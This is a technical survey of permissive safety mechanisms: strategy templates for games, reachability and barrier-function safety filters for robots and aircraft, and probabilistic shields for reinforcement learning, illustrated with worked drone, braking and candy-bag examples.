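Bouyer and colleagues find the best score by translating the problem into a game with payoffs. At each vertex, the system chooses a set of moves to allow and incurs a penalty for blocking the rest, and its opponent then picks one of the allowed moves. A vertex with 20 moves has more than a million such sets. To avoid listing all the sets, they have the system decide on one move at a time, which keeps the game to a polynomial size.

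This puts the question "is there a winning strategy with an average penalty of at most x?" in both NP and coNP. If the answer is yes, there is a proof of it that a computer can check in polynomial time, and likewise if the answer is no. Actually computing the best score takes time on the order of

|Q|^(d+3) · |E| · W

where |Q| is the number of vertices, |E| the number of edges, d the number of priorities and W the largest penalty. This is manageable when there are few priorities and the penalties are small whole numbers.

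### Templates that describe many strategies

Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, compute a description of many winning strategies at once instead of a single strategy. Their *strategy template* places three kinds of condition on the system's edges:

- The system must never take an *unsafe* edge.
- It may take a *co-live* edge only finitely many times.
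- A *live-group* is a set of edges. If the play visits the starting vertices of the group infinitely often, it must also take edges from the group infinitely often.

In temporal logic, where □◇ means "infinitely often" and src(H) is the set of starting vertices of the group H, the last condition is

□◇ src(H) → □◇ H

The template for the robot at the dock needs only one live-group, containing the edge for delivery. A robot that waits five times or a million times before delivering complies with this template, but one that waits forever does not. The template therefore covers every possible limit on waiting, which no single strategy can do. It can do this because it rules out only an endless series of waits and does not list the allowed moves at each moment. For the same reason, it does not specify when the robot should stop waiting, so the designer still has to pick a strategy that complies.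 One simple choice is to delete the unsafe and co-live edges and take turns among the rest.

When the system must visit a goal infinitely often, the algorithm builds a set of vertices outwards from the goal. It first adds all the vertices from which neither player can avoid reaching the goal. It then finds the system vertices with an edge into the set, makes those edges a live-group, adds the vertices to the set and repeats. Each live-group brings the play one stage closer to the goal. For parity conditions in general, computing a template takes the same worst-case time as a standard algorithm that finds only one winning strategy.

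For safety games, the template covers all winning strategies. For other requirements, it can miss some. One example in the paper is a strategy that relies on the environment to help and has a fallback in case it doesn't. In terms of parcels, suppose the robot can deliver a parcel itself or give it to a courier, who either delivers it or brings it back. A good strategy is to try the courier first and deliver the parcel in person only if it comes back. But the template has a live-group containing only the robot's own delivery. If the courier always delivers, the robot never has to, so the strategy violates the template even though every parcel arrives.

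Some templates cover all winning strategies. Anand and colleagues credit them to earlier work by Baier and others, but describe them as more complicated, harder to compute and more restrictive when a designer combines several requirements.

### Adding requirements and losing moves

Templates are easiest to justify when requirements change. To add a requirement, a designer computes a template for it alone and adds its conditions to the existing ones. The combined template works if it has no conflicts, meaning that every vertex keeps at least one edge that is neither unsafe nor co-live, and every starting vertex of a live-group keeps such an edge within the group. If there is a conflict, the algorithm also requires the play to eventually stop visiting the vertices involved, and recomputes the templates.

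This can fail even when a solution exists. In one of Anand and colleagues' examples, the system can meet two requirements together by staying on one vertex forever. The template for one requirement excludes this option and has the system repeatedly take edges that the other requirement allows only finitely often. The algorithm then finds no vertex from which the system can win, although it can win from all of them.

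Anand and colleagues tested the method with their tool, PeSTel, on games adapted from an annual competition for synthesis software. They compared PeSTel with GenZiel, an established algorithm that always finds the full winning region.

| Games | Requirements arrive | PeSTel, mean time | GenZiel, mean time | PeSTel faster in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 converted games | together | 343 ms | 64 ms | 74% |
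| over 1,400 games with random requirements | together | 60 ms | 47 ms | 93% |
| over 1,400 games with random requirements | one at a time | 91 ms | 208 ms | 97% |

PeSTel was faster in most games even when all the requirements arrived together, but a few slow games raised its average time. In most of these, the system could not win from any state, which GenZiel detects early. When requirements arrived one at a time, GenZiel restarted each time, while PeSTel reused its templates. PeSTel exceeded the ten-second limit in one or two games, but it never returned an incomplete winning region. That is encouraging, although the requirements in the larger set were random, and those that engineers write for the same machine may conflict more or less often.

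A template also helps when a move becomes unavailable, such as when a motor fails. The designer marks the edge as unsafe, and if this causes no conflict, the remaining template is still winning. Anand and colleagues tested this on more than 200 games. Even with 30% of the edges faulty, most games had no conflict, and the conflicts that occurred affected only a few vertices.

### Batteries, simultaneous moves and learned policies

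*Quantitative Strategy Templates* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to systems with a limited resource. In an *energy game*, each edge adds to or drains a battery whose charge must never fall below zero. The template assigns each edge the lowest charge at which the system may take it. If an edge drains three units and leads to a vertex from which the system needs at least two, it requires a charge of five. This template covers every winning strategy, as one would expect, because the charge falls below zero at a definite moment in any violation. In games where only the long-run average gain must not be negative, the paper's template covers all winning strategies with finite memory but not those that need infinite memory.

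Other problems arise when both sides move at once. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two robots on a small grid, one of which has to reach a green cell while the other is somewhere else. If the first robot's moves are predictable, the second can always block it, so the first has to choose at random. The template specifies which moves must have some chance of occurring. These templates do not always cover every winning strategy either. In tests on four games, adding one more goal to visit infinitely often caused a conflict in at most 36% of random samples. Conflicts were more frequent with more goals, or when the system had to avoid some states from a certain point on.

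*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) uses templates as shields for policies that an agent has already learned. Earlier shields mostly enforced safety alone, but this one also pushes the agent towards a goal by adjusting the probabilities of its actions. The shield sets the probability of unsafe actions to zero and lowers that of a co-live action each time the agent takes it. For each live-group, it counts how often the agent could have taken one of the group's actions but did not. It adds γ times this count to the probability of each of those actions and rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. It then removes any action whose probability is no higher than a threshold θ, and rescales again.

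Suppose the robot's learned policy is to wait with probability 0.9 and deliver with probability 0.1, and let γ be 0.1 and θ be 0.05. After ten waits in a row, the chance of delivering on the next step is 55%. After 170 waits, the chance of another wait falls to 5%, and the shield rules it out. The template sets no limit on waiting, but the shield does, and that limit depends on the designer's choice of γ and θ. A smaller γ interferes less but lets the robot wait longer. The paper proves that, for any fixed history length and any chosen amount, γ and θ can be set so that the shield lowers the probability of histories of that length that can still lead to success by no more than that amount.

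The researchers tested the shield on 383 random grids. On each grid, a robot had learned to collect rewards in one area, and the shield also had to make it keep visiting another. They compared this with making the learned policy slightly more random, so that the robot would eventually reach the second area by chance. At similar reward, the shielded robot visited that area much more often than the robot with the randomized policy. Raising γ increased the visits further but reduced the reward, especially when the two areas were far apart. The tests did not include the closest earlier shields, whose software was not accessible.

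## Safety filters for robots and aircraft

Robots and aircraft have positions and speeds that vary continuously, and momentum keeps the machines moving after a command to stop. Engineers protect such machines with a *safety filter*, which checks each command from the ordinary controller and either passes it to the motors or changes it. The ordinary controller can be a human pilot, a conventional program or a neural network that is still learning.

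### The largest set of safe states

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* is a method for computing the states from which a machine can still stay safe, the counterpart of the winning region in a safety game. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, describe the machine's motion by

ẋ = f(x, u, d)

where x is the state, ẋ its rate of change, u the command and d the *disturbance*, which covers everything the model leaves out, such as wind. The designer does not know d but assumes that it stays within some bound. A function l(x) measures how far the machine is from failure, for example by its distance to the nearest obstacle, and is negative in any state that counts as a failure. The *value function* is then

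V(x) = inf_β sup_u inf_t l(ξ(t))

Here ξ is the path that starts at x, and t ranges over all future times. The controller chooses commands u to maximize the lowest value of l on the path (sup), while the disturbance responds to those commands with a strategy β that minimizes it (inf). V(x) is therefore the closest the machine comes to failure under the best commands and the worst disturbance.

If V(x) is negative, the disturbance can force a failure whatever the controller does. If it is zero or more, some way of steering keeps the machine safe forever. As Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, point out, it follows directly that the states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the largest set that any filter could keep safe. Fisac and colleagues' filter applies

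- the proposed command, if V(x) > 0
- the safest command, otherwise

The safest command raises V fastest against the worst disturbance. Because the machine moves continuously, it can leave the safe set only by crossing the boundary, where V = 0, so the filter only needs to act there. Engineers call a filter that acts only at the boundary *least-restrictive*.

V is hard to compute because the standard method solves a differential equation on a grid of states, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) updated safe sets at least ten times faster than earlier work by splitting the problem into parts, starting from the previous solution and adapting the grid. Their largest example was a simulated quadcopter with ten state variables.

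### What it costs not to know the brakes

The value function has a simple formula for a vehicle driving straight towards a wall. If the vehicle is s metres away, moves at v metres per second and can brake at a metres per second squared, it needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. The closest it has to come to the wall is

V = s − v²/(2a)

For a vehicle moving toward the wall at 10 m/s, with brakes that can slow it at 5 m/s², V reaches zero 10 m from the wall. The least-restrictive filter doesn't intervene before that point, then brakes fully.

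Now suppose the designer knows only that the brakes deliver between 4 and 5 m/s². The filter has to work in the worst case, 4 m/s², so it must act 12.5 m from the wall instead of 10 m. If the brakes do deliver 5 m/s², a vehicle traveling at 10 m/s could still stop safely from 11 m away, but the filter will not let it get that close at that speed. The extra distance grows with the square of the speed, so at 20 m/s the filter has to act at 50 m instead of 40 m.

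Overestimating the brakes is more dangerous than underestimating them. If the filter assumes a deceleration of 5 m/s² and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s², a vehicle traveling at 10 m/s starts braking 10 m from the wall and hits it at about 4.5 m/s.

The filter is maximally permissive for the bound it assumes, just as a factory supervisor is for its model of the plant. A tighter bound gives a larger safe set, provided the bound still holds.

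### Acting late or changing little

The least-restrictive filter interferes in as few states as possible, but when it does interfere, it can change the command completely. A filter based on *control barrier functions* is instead designed to change the command as little as possible at each moment.

A barrier function h(x) is zero or more on a set of safe states and negative outside it. It must always be possible to find a command u that satisfies

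ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that command, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. The filter picks the allowed command closest to the proposed one:

minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

If the command enters the equations of motion linearly and its limits are linear too, this is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve many times a second. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) applies the method to cruise control and lane keeping.

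In the braking example with brakes of 5 m/s², we can use h = s − v²/10, which is the same as V. If the vehicle brakes at b, then ḣ = −v + vb/5. Taking α(h) = kh, with k a constant, turns the inequality into a minimum for the braking:

b ≥ 5(1 − kh/v)

The table gives the braking that each filter imposes on a driver coasting at 10 m/s at a given distance from the wall.

| Distance to wall | h | Least-restrictive filter | Barrier filter, k = 1 | Barrier filter, k = 2 |
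|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 m | 5 | 0 | 2.5 m/s² | 0 |
| 12 m | 2 | 0 | 4 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 5 m/s² |

With k = 1, the barrier filter starts to brake just inside 20 m and never has to brake fully, because the vehicle slows down on the way. But it prevents the vehicle from coasting at 15 m, where coasting is still safe. The barrier filter is therefore less permissive than the least-restrictive filter, even though both keep the vehicle within the same set of states. A larger k makes the barrier filter act later and more sharply, more like the least-restrictive filter.

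The barrier filter can also restrict which states the machine may enter. The value function is unique, but many functions satisfy the barrier inequality, and Wang and colleagues note that the safe sets these functions define are often smaller than the largest one. There is no general method for finding a good barrier function, but one option is to compute it by reachability. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes a modified value function that, like a barrier function, is allowed to fall while the machine is far from the boundary.

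Waiting for the boundary can also make the controls switch rapidly back and forth, which engineers call *chattering*. Suppose the filter assumes the brakes slow the vehicle at 4 m/s², but they actually slow it at 5 m/s². At 12.5 m the filter brakes fully, the vehicle slows faster than the model predicts, and V rises above zero. The filter then releases the brakes, the coasting vehicle reaches the boundary again almost immediately, and the filter brakes again. The brakes alternate between zero and full force until the vehicle stops, and they are on about four-fifths of the time. The barrier filter's command normally changes gradually, and *Characterizing Safety* (2019) gives conditions under which it is a continuous function of the state.

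Even the least-restrictive filter forbids more than it has to. At the boundary it allows only the safest command, although others may also keep the machine safe. For example, a drone flying diagonally towards a wall could turn to fly along it, but the filter would push it straight back. *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) describes a compromise that intervenes only at the boundary and then picks the safe command closest to the proposed one. This makes the control smoother and leaves more freedom. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that such a rule would be enough in principle, but they prefer the safest command because it moves the machine further from danger in case the model is wrong.

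### A quadrotor that learns to fly

Fisac and colleagues tested their filter on quadrotors that were learning to control their own altitude. A separate controller kept the vehicle level, so the safety analysis needed only two state variables, altitude and vertical speed. The vehicle had to avoid touching the floor at 0 m or the ceiling at 2.8 m. The disturbance d was an unknown vertical acceleration.

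In the first experiment, the filter assumed a disturbance of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction, and the target path alternated between 1.5 m and 0.1 m above the floor. The vehicle never crashed, even though the learning algorithm started with all its settings at zero and so began by letting it fall from mid-air. When the vehicle reached the boundary of the safe set, the filter ordered full thrust and brought it to a hover just above the ground. The vehicle chattered there for a while as the learning algorithm repeatedly regained control and quickly lost it. After about 40 seconds the vehicle climbed, and after 60 seconds it was roughly following the target path. From then on, the filter stepped in only on the steep descents.

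The filter's interventions slowed the learning, though. The algorithm learns from the results of its own commands, and when the filter overrode them, the data contained little about what they would have done.

This filter has no margin for a disturbance outside the assumed bound, which is the main objection to least-restrictive filters. Fisac and colleagues explain that a wide bound shrinks the safe set and can even leave it empty, while a narrow one may underestimate the real disturbances, in which case the safety guarantee may not hold for the real machine. They start with a wide bound, narrow it using flight data, and check during flight whether it still holds.

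They estimate the disturbance with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that infers an unknown function from scattered measurements and gives an uncertainty for each estimate. The new bound at each state is the range that contains the disturbance with 95% probability. Between updates, the system continually calculates the probability that the bound is right at the current state. If that probability falls below a threshold, the filter takes over, even when V is well above zero.

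A result by Fisac and colleagues gives a mathematical reason for acting early. They prove that the bound only has to hold at every state along a single contour of V, at any level from zero up to the machine's current value, because the safest command then keeps the machine from crossing that contour. The higher V is when the filter takes over, the more contours there are at which the machine could be stopped.

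The second experiment tested this. After ten seconds of flight, the system computed a new bound from very little data, and the resulting safe set was too permissive. The vehicle soon measured disturbances close to the edge of the bound, and the filter repeatedly kept it away from the ground. With 20 seconds of data, the system computed a third safe set, smaller than the second but larger than the original. Loss of confidence caused no further interventions, and the vehicle ended up with more freedom than the original bound allowed.

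In the third experiment, a fan on the floor blew air at a lighter quadrotor about 45 seconds into the flight. The filter accounted for disturbances of up to 2 m/s², and the data did not change this bound. The vehicle hit the ground several times without the confidence check. When the check was used, the filter detected the mismatch near the floor and kept the vehicle out of the airflow for the rest of the flight.

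These results are encouraging, but they come from individual flights along a single axis. The check used in flight guarantees only that V is unlikely to fall at the current state, not that the whole flight will be safe. The fan's effect grew stronger towards the floor, so the vehicle could detect it before getting into danger. A sudden gust close to the ground would probably leave much less time to detect it.

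The same approach would work for the vehicle and the wall. A designer could start by assuming that the brakes slow the vehicle at 4 m/s². If many stops all exceeded 4.8 m/s², the designer could then reduce the braking distance from 12.5 m to about 10.4 m. But if all those stops were on dry roads, the new distance would be too short on ice, and the filter would have to detect the ice from the first moments of braking.

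### Filters that work from camera images

Many failures are hard to express as distances and speeds. A robot lifting an open bag of candy must not spill the candy, but nobody has a usable equation for how the bag, the candy and the gripper move together. Since 2025, researchers have instead applied reachability to *world models*, neural networks that compress camera images into lists of numbers, called *latent states*, and predict how each action will change them.

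Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, train a classifier on human-labelled images to recognise failures in the latent state. A learning algorithm then approximates the value function by trying actions inside the world model, so it doesn't need more real spills to learn from.

The first test of the method used a simulated car that has to avoid an obstacle, where the exact answer could be computed for comparison. The filter's only inputs were images and the car's heading. It wrongly classified 2.1% of states as unsafe and 0.3% as safe. The learned controller avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states from which the exact controller could.

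A real robot arm then picked up the bag. A controller trained on bad demonstrations spilled candy in 73.4% of its runs. With the filter, it spilled in 4 runs out of 15, and in three of those only one piece fell out. A well-trained controller did equally well with and without the filter, so in this test the filter did not hinder good behaviour. The filter also worked on bags of the same candy in other colours. But it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of stiffer bag from another brand, neither of which was in the world model's training data.

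The filter no longer has the guarantee that reachability gives when the equations are known. Even a perfect solution would keep the robot safe only within the world model's predictions, and the world model, the failure classifier and the value function V can all be wrong. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy state that their implementation has no formal assurances. They add a margin by making the filter act when V falls to 0.3 or 0.4 instead of zero, but no calculation shows that this margin is large enough.

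Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, used a similar candy task to compare the two kinds of filter. To turn the learned value function into a barrier function, they trained a classifier whose output changes gradually, because an output that jumps at the edge of failure gives little sign of which actions bring the robot closer to it. They also trained the value function on the ordinary controller's actions as well as the safest ones. They then tested each filter 20 times from each of three starting positions.

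| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Least-restrictive | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier function | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The least-restrictive filter prevented every spill but did not increase the number of successful lifts. It stopped the robot from lifting the bag badly without guiding it towards a better grip. The barrier filter made small corrections to the robot's movements earlier, which often led to a safe grip. In a simulated driving task, both filters avoided every collision, and the barrier filter's corrections were 45% smaller on average. On these tasks at least, the least-restrictive filter was less useful, although it is more permissive in theory. The barrier filter still depends on the ordinary controller, which may get stuck if the filter pushes the robot into a position that did not occur in training.

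### Safe actions that look like unsafe ones

A filter that works from a latent state cannot use information that the world model has discarded. Like the supervisor with no sensor on the press's hatch, it has to apply the same restrictions to situations it cannot tell apart, so it may have to block safe actions along with unsafe ones.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how many needless refusals this causes. They sort recorded actions into groups with similar latent states and similar commands. A filter that makes one decision for each group and must refuse every recorded hazard also has to refuse the safe actions in that hazard's group. They prove that the proportion of safe actions that share a group with a hazard is the minimum any such filter must refuse.

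One experiment compared three safety filter designs on a simulated ball that has to pass through a maze with a block in it. The first uses the world model's latent state as it is, the second also trains the world model on safety labels, and the third adds a separate image encoder trained only on those labels. The minimum refusal rate was 96–97% for the unchanged world model, 94–96% for the jointly trained one and 44–46% for the separate encoder.

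A usable filter needs finer decisions than this, so they also trained a classifier for each design. They set its threshold by *conformal calibration*, which uses held-out hazards to keep the chance of accepting a new one at or below a chosen level, here 2%. The table compares the results when an unchanged planner steers the ball. (In the steering runs, the separate encoder used a slightly different classifier, which refused 19% of safe actions.)

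| Filter | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 72% | 48% |
| World model's latent state | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| Jointly trained latent state | 32% | 32% | 1% |
| Separate safety encoder | 16% | 72% | 7% |

With the separate encoder, the ball reached as many goals as with no filter and had far fewer collisions. It collided a little more often than under the other two filters, partly because those filters often stopped the ball altogether. So better information about the block made the filter more permissive at the same calibrated level, much as better knowledge of the brakes does for the vehicle.

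The 2% guarantee is weaker than that of exact reachability because it holds only on average, over hazards like those in the calibration data, which came from random actions rather than the planner's proposals. The filter can also accept some kinds of hazard far more often than the average. On the unchanged world model, it accepted 1.8% of all hazards but 15.3% of those caused by the block, because the model's latent state contained no information about the block.

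### When the learned model is wrong

The objection that a filter relies too heavily on its model is stronger for learned models, because their errors are harder to predict. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, show this with a simulated car that enters a slippery zone and moves 1.5 times as fast as the world model predicts. The existing learned filters reacted too late and the car crashed. One of them, from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), treats a prediction as unsafe if several networks disagree about it, but in the slippery zone the networks agreed and were all wrong.

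Cao and Bansal's filter compares what the world model predicted with what the camera then shows. It works as follows:

1. Measure the distance between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the new image.
2. Use recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction. The radius grows after large errors and shrinks after small ones, up to a fixed maximum.
3. Find the lowest safety value within that radius.
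4. Override the proposed action if this lowest value is below the threshold.

The radius starts at its maximum because there are no errors to learn from yet. This applies the idea behind Fisac and colleagues' wide initial bound to a latent state instead of a physical force.

In 480 runs, a real robot arm replayed recorded attempts to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can, some of which had succeeded and some of which had failed. Under familiar conditions, all the filters rescued many of the failed attempts. When the world model received delayed images, Cao and Bansal's filter rescued twice as many as the best of the others.

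In a simulated task where a robot arm had to move a globe without knocking over a vase, the new filter's extra caution left more episodes unfinished once the researchers disturbed the world model. The filter based on disagreement had the fewest failures under those conditions, but it often stalled the robot. Cao and Bansal argue that an unfinished task is better than a broken vase, because the robot can still try again. That seems right for a vase, though stalling could itself be dangerous in traffic or during surgery.

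Their method also gives no formal guarantee of safety, because they prove only a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings for the real robot, this limit is 45% of time steps plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer, and it holds with at least 75% probability. The proof also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not be true once the filter starts to change what the robot does. The evidence that the filter prevents accidents therefore comes only from the tests.

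## Shields that accept a small probability of harm

A factory supervisor or an exact reachability filter rules out failure, as long as its model is right. Random events often make that impossible. A drone can lose a motor on any flight, so a constraint that allowed no risk would keep it on the ground. A designer can instead limit the total risk, for example to a 1% chance of a crash on each flight. But once the limit is above zero, there may no longer be a single best constraint.

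### Risk in a Markov decision process

In a Markov decision process with a start state and a set of bad states, let P(s, a, s′) be the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A policy can randomize its actions and base them on the whole history. It is safe if its probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most a threshold ν. This probability covers one run from the start, so the risk of harm grows over repeated runs. For example, 100 independent flights with a 1% crash risk each carry a 63% chance of at least one crash.

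Let V(s) be the lowest risk that any policy can achieve from state s. In a bad state it is 1, and in any other state

V(s) = minₐ Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states. V is the smallest function that satisfies these equations. A computer can approximate it by starting from 0 in every state that isn't bad and applying the formula repeatedly.

In an example adapted from Heck and colleagues, a drone has to pass two lakes and then land. At each lake it can fly around, which is safe, or straight across, which destroys it one time in ten. Landing, which it can't avoid, also destroys it one time in ten. Its total risk is 10% if it flies around both lakes, 19% if it crosses one and 27.1% if it crosses both. With a threshold of 20%, it may cross either lake but not both.

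### The classical shield

Alshiekh and colleagues designed their shield for reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and adjusts its policy based on the rewards. Without a constraint, such an agent will sometimes try a dangerous action just because it has not tried it before. The shield either gives the agent a list of permitted actions or replaces any forbidden action the agent proposes. A shield that replaces actions has to stay in place after training, because the agent may never learn to stop proposing the forbidden ones.

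Alshiekh and colleagues prove two properties of the shield. *Correctness* means that no run violates the safety requirement. *Minimal interference* means that the shield blocks an action only if allowing it could make a violation unavoidable.

In one example, an agent learns to operate the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank, which must never overflow or run dry. The open valve lets in one to two litres per second, users draw up to one litre per second, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the tank could gain six litres before the valve may close again. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until it holds at least four litres, because the tank could lose three litres before the valve may reopen. Otherwise, the agent is free to look for the cheapest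 way to run the heater.

The shield is computed by solving a safety game on a coarse model of the environment. It allows every action that is certain to stay in the winning region. The proof of minimal interference starts from the fact that if the shield blocks an action, then whatever the agent does afterwards, some sequence of events that the coarse model allows leads to a violation. The proof constructs a Markov decision process that fits the coarse model and everything observed so far, and that gives every such sequence a positive probability. In that process, no shield could allow the action and still rule out a violation.

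In the proof, any positive probability of harm is unacceptable, so a classical shield blocks an action that does harm once in a million times just as it blocks one that always does. If every action carries some tiny risk, the shield blocks them all. This happens to the drone, because even its safest route ends in a risky landing. For such cases, Heck and colleagues extend the classical shield so that it allows only the actions that keep the risk as low as possible. The drone then has to fly around both lakes, although it could cross one and stay within the 20% threshold.

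### Comparing each action with the safest one

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed a more tolerant rule, now known as a *delta-shield*. Let Q(s, a) be the lowest risk the agent can still achieve after taking action a in state s. The shield allows the action if

δ · Q(s, a) ≤ V(s)

where the designer picks δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows everything. With δ = 0.5, it allows actions up to twice as risky as the safest one.

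The comparison is relative because in some states every action is dangerous, and a fixed limit would block them all. A delta-shield always allows the safest action. It also takes little computation to run, since a table can hold all the risks. Jansen and colleagues tested it on the game Pac-Man and on service robots in a warehouse. The shielded agents violated the safety requirement less often than unshielded ones and needed far fewer practice episodes.

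A delta-shield limits the risk of each step, but the risks of many allowed steps can add up to an unacceptable total. At either lake, the drone's lowest achievable risk is 10% if it flies around and 19% if it crosses. A shield with δ = 0.5 allows both crossings, which brings the total risk to 27.1%. With ten lakes, it would allow all ten crossings, and the total risk would be 69%. Raising δ above about 0.53 blocks every crossing. No value of δ gives the right rule, which is to allow one crossing and no more.

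Multiplying by δ causes another problem. If the lowest achievable risk in a state is zero, any δ above zero makes the delta-shield block every risky action there, just as the classical shield does. An additive version avoids this by limiting the difference between an action's risk and the lowest achievable risk, instead of their ratio, but the differences can still add up.

### Why there may be no best shield

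Heck and colleagues define a shield as a function that determines what the agent actually does, given the history so far and either the action the agent proposes or the probabilities with which it would choose each action. The shield receives no information about what the agent would do in situations that have not come up. A shield is maximally permissive here if it leaves every safe policy unchanged. Heck and colleagues prove that for every threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a Markov decision process with only five states in which no shield is both sound and maximally permissive.

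Take a threshold of 0.5. From the start, a fair coin sends the agent left or right. On either branch, it can take a careful action, which ends the run harmlessly, or a risky action, which always ends in harm. The five states are the start, the two branches, the harmless end and the harmful one. There are four policies that don't choose at random:

| Action on the left | Action on the right | Probability of harm | Safe at threshold 0.5? |
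|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 0 | yes |
| risky | careful | 0.5 | yes |
| careful | risky | 0.5 | yes |
| risky | risky | 1 | no |

Suppose a shield leaves all the safe policies unchanged, and an agent proposes the risky action on both branches. If the coin sends the agent left, the shield's inputs are that the agent went left and that it proposes the risky action. An agent that is risky only on the left would produce the same inputs. That second agent is safe, so the shield must allow the action. By the same argument, it must allow the risky action on the right. The shield therefore never blocks the agent that is risky on both branches, so harm is certain and the shield is not sound.

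The same argument works for other thresholds with different probabilities at the start. For a threshold of 1%, the start could lead directly to harm with probability 0.5%, to each branch with probability 0.5%, and otherwise to the harmless end. One risky action then brings the total probability of harm to exactly 1%, and two bring it to 1.5%.

At a threshold of zero the problem disappears, because a risky action on the left is unacceptable whatever the agent would do on the right. Above zero, whether that action is acceptable depends on what the agent would do on the right, which the shield cannot observe. Merging two sound shields can fail for the same reason. If one allows the risky action only on the left and the other only on the right, the merged shield allows it on both sides, and the total risk may exceed the threshold.

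Some processes do have a best shield, which is consistent with the theorem. For example, if the drone doesn't choose its route at random, the only chance events are crashes, which end the flight. A shield that remembers whether the drone has crossed the first lake can then allow exactly the safe policies. A process can lack a best shield when chance leads to several situations and the agent can take risks in more than one of them. Most realistic tasks are probably like that.

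### Making an assumption about the other branches

A shield that follows only one branch has to rely on some assumption about the rest. Heck and colleagues define an *optimistic shield*, which assumes that the agent is as careful as possible everywhere else. It adds up the extra risk the agent has taken on the observed path:

extra risk = Σ Pr(hₖ) · (Q(sₖ, dₖ) − V(sₖ))

Here hₖ is the history up to step k, Pr(hₖ) is its probability, sₖ is the state at step k, and dₖ is the agent's choice in that state. The shield allows a choice if the total, including that choice, is at most ν − V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state.

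The drone's allowance is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Crossing the first lake uses 0.09. The drone survives that with probability 0.9, so crossing the second lake would use another 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081. That would exceed the allowance, so the shield correctly blocks it. The optimistic shield fails on the two branches, however. The allowance is 0.5, and a risky action on either branch uses exactly 0.5, so the shield allows the risky action whichever way the coin falls. In general, an optimistic shield leaves every safe policy unchanged, but it is not sound. It guarantees only that the choices on any single path could have come from a safe policy.

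A *pessimistic shield* assumes that the agent acts as dangerously as possible everywhere else. It starts from the highest possible risk and allows a risky choice only after the agent's careful choices have brought that risk down to the threshold. This makes it sound but strict. The drone's highest possible risk is 27.1%, and flying around the first lake reduces it to 19%, so the shield then allows the drone to cross the second lake. It never allows the drone to cross the first lake, although crossing the first and flying around the second would be safe. On the two branches, it forbids both risky actions. In Heck and colleagues' tests, the pessimistic shield permitted the same actions as the classical one.

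### Shields that cannot be loosened

Since a best sound shield may not exist, Heck and colleagues look for *saturated* ones. A shield is saturated if it is sound and would become unsound if it allowed any further policy. In the example with two branches, one saturated shield allows the risky action only on the left, and another allows it only on the right. There are also infinitely many in between. For any p from 0 to 1, a shield can let the agent take the risky action with probability at most p on the left and at most 1 − p on the right. The total risk is then at most

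0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5

None of these shields allows everything that another does, so permissiveness alone gives no reason to prefer one.

Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but their proof gives no way to compute one. (For processes that can loop, it even relies on the axiom of choice.) They therefore approach a saturated shield gradually, using the agent's own behaviour:

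1. Start with the extended classical shield.
2. Let the agent run for one episode, and record every choice it proposes, including those the shield blocks.
3. After the episode, take each recorded choice in turn and calculate the highest risk that any agent could cause if the shield allowed that choice too. If this is at most ν, add the choice to what the shield allows.
4. Use the new shield for the next episode, and repeat.

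Every shield in this sequence is sound. The shield blocks a risky choice the first time it comes up, and may allow it from the next episode on. An offline version does the same using a log of earlier runs.

The shield must not change during an episode, even though each single change would pass the check. Suppose it could change right after the coin sent the agent left or right. It would then allow the risky action on whichever branch the agent reached, and an agent that took the risky action on both branches would always cause harm. If the shield changes only at the end of an episode, the one branch where it allows the risky action is fixed before the next coin toss.

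The outcome depends on the order in which the agent faces the choices. If the coin first sends the agent left, the shield uses up the whole allowance there and never permits the risky action on the right, even if that action would be more useful.

### How much the shields allowed in tests

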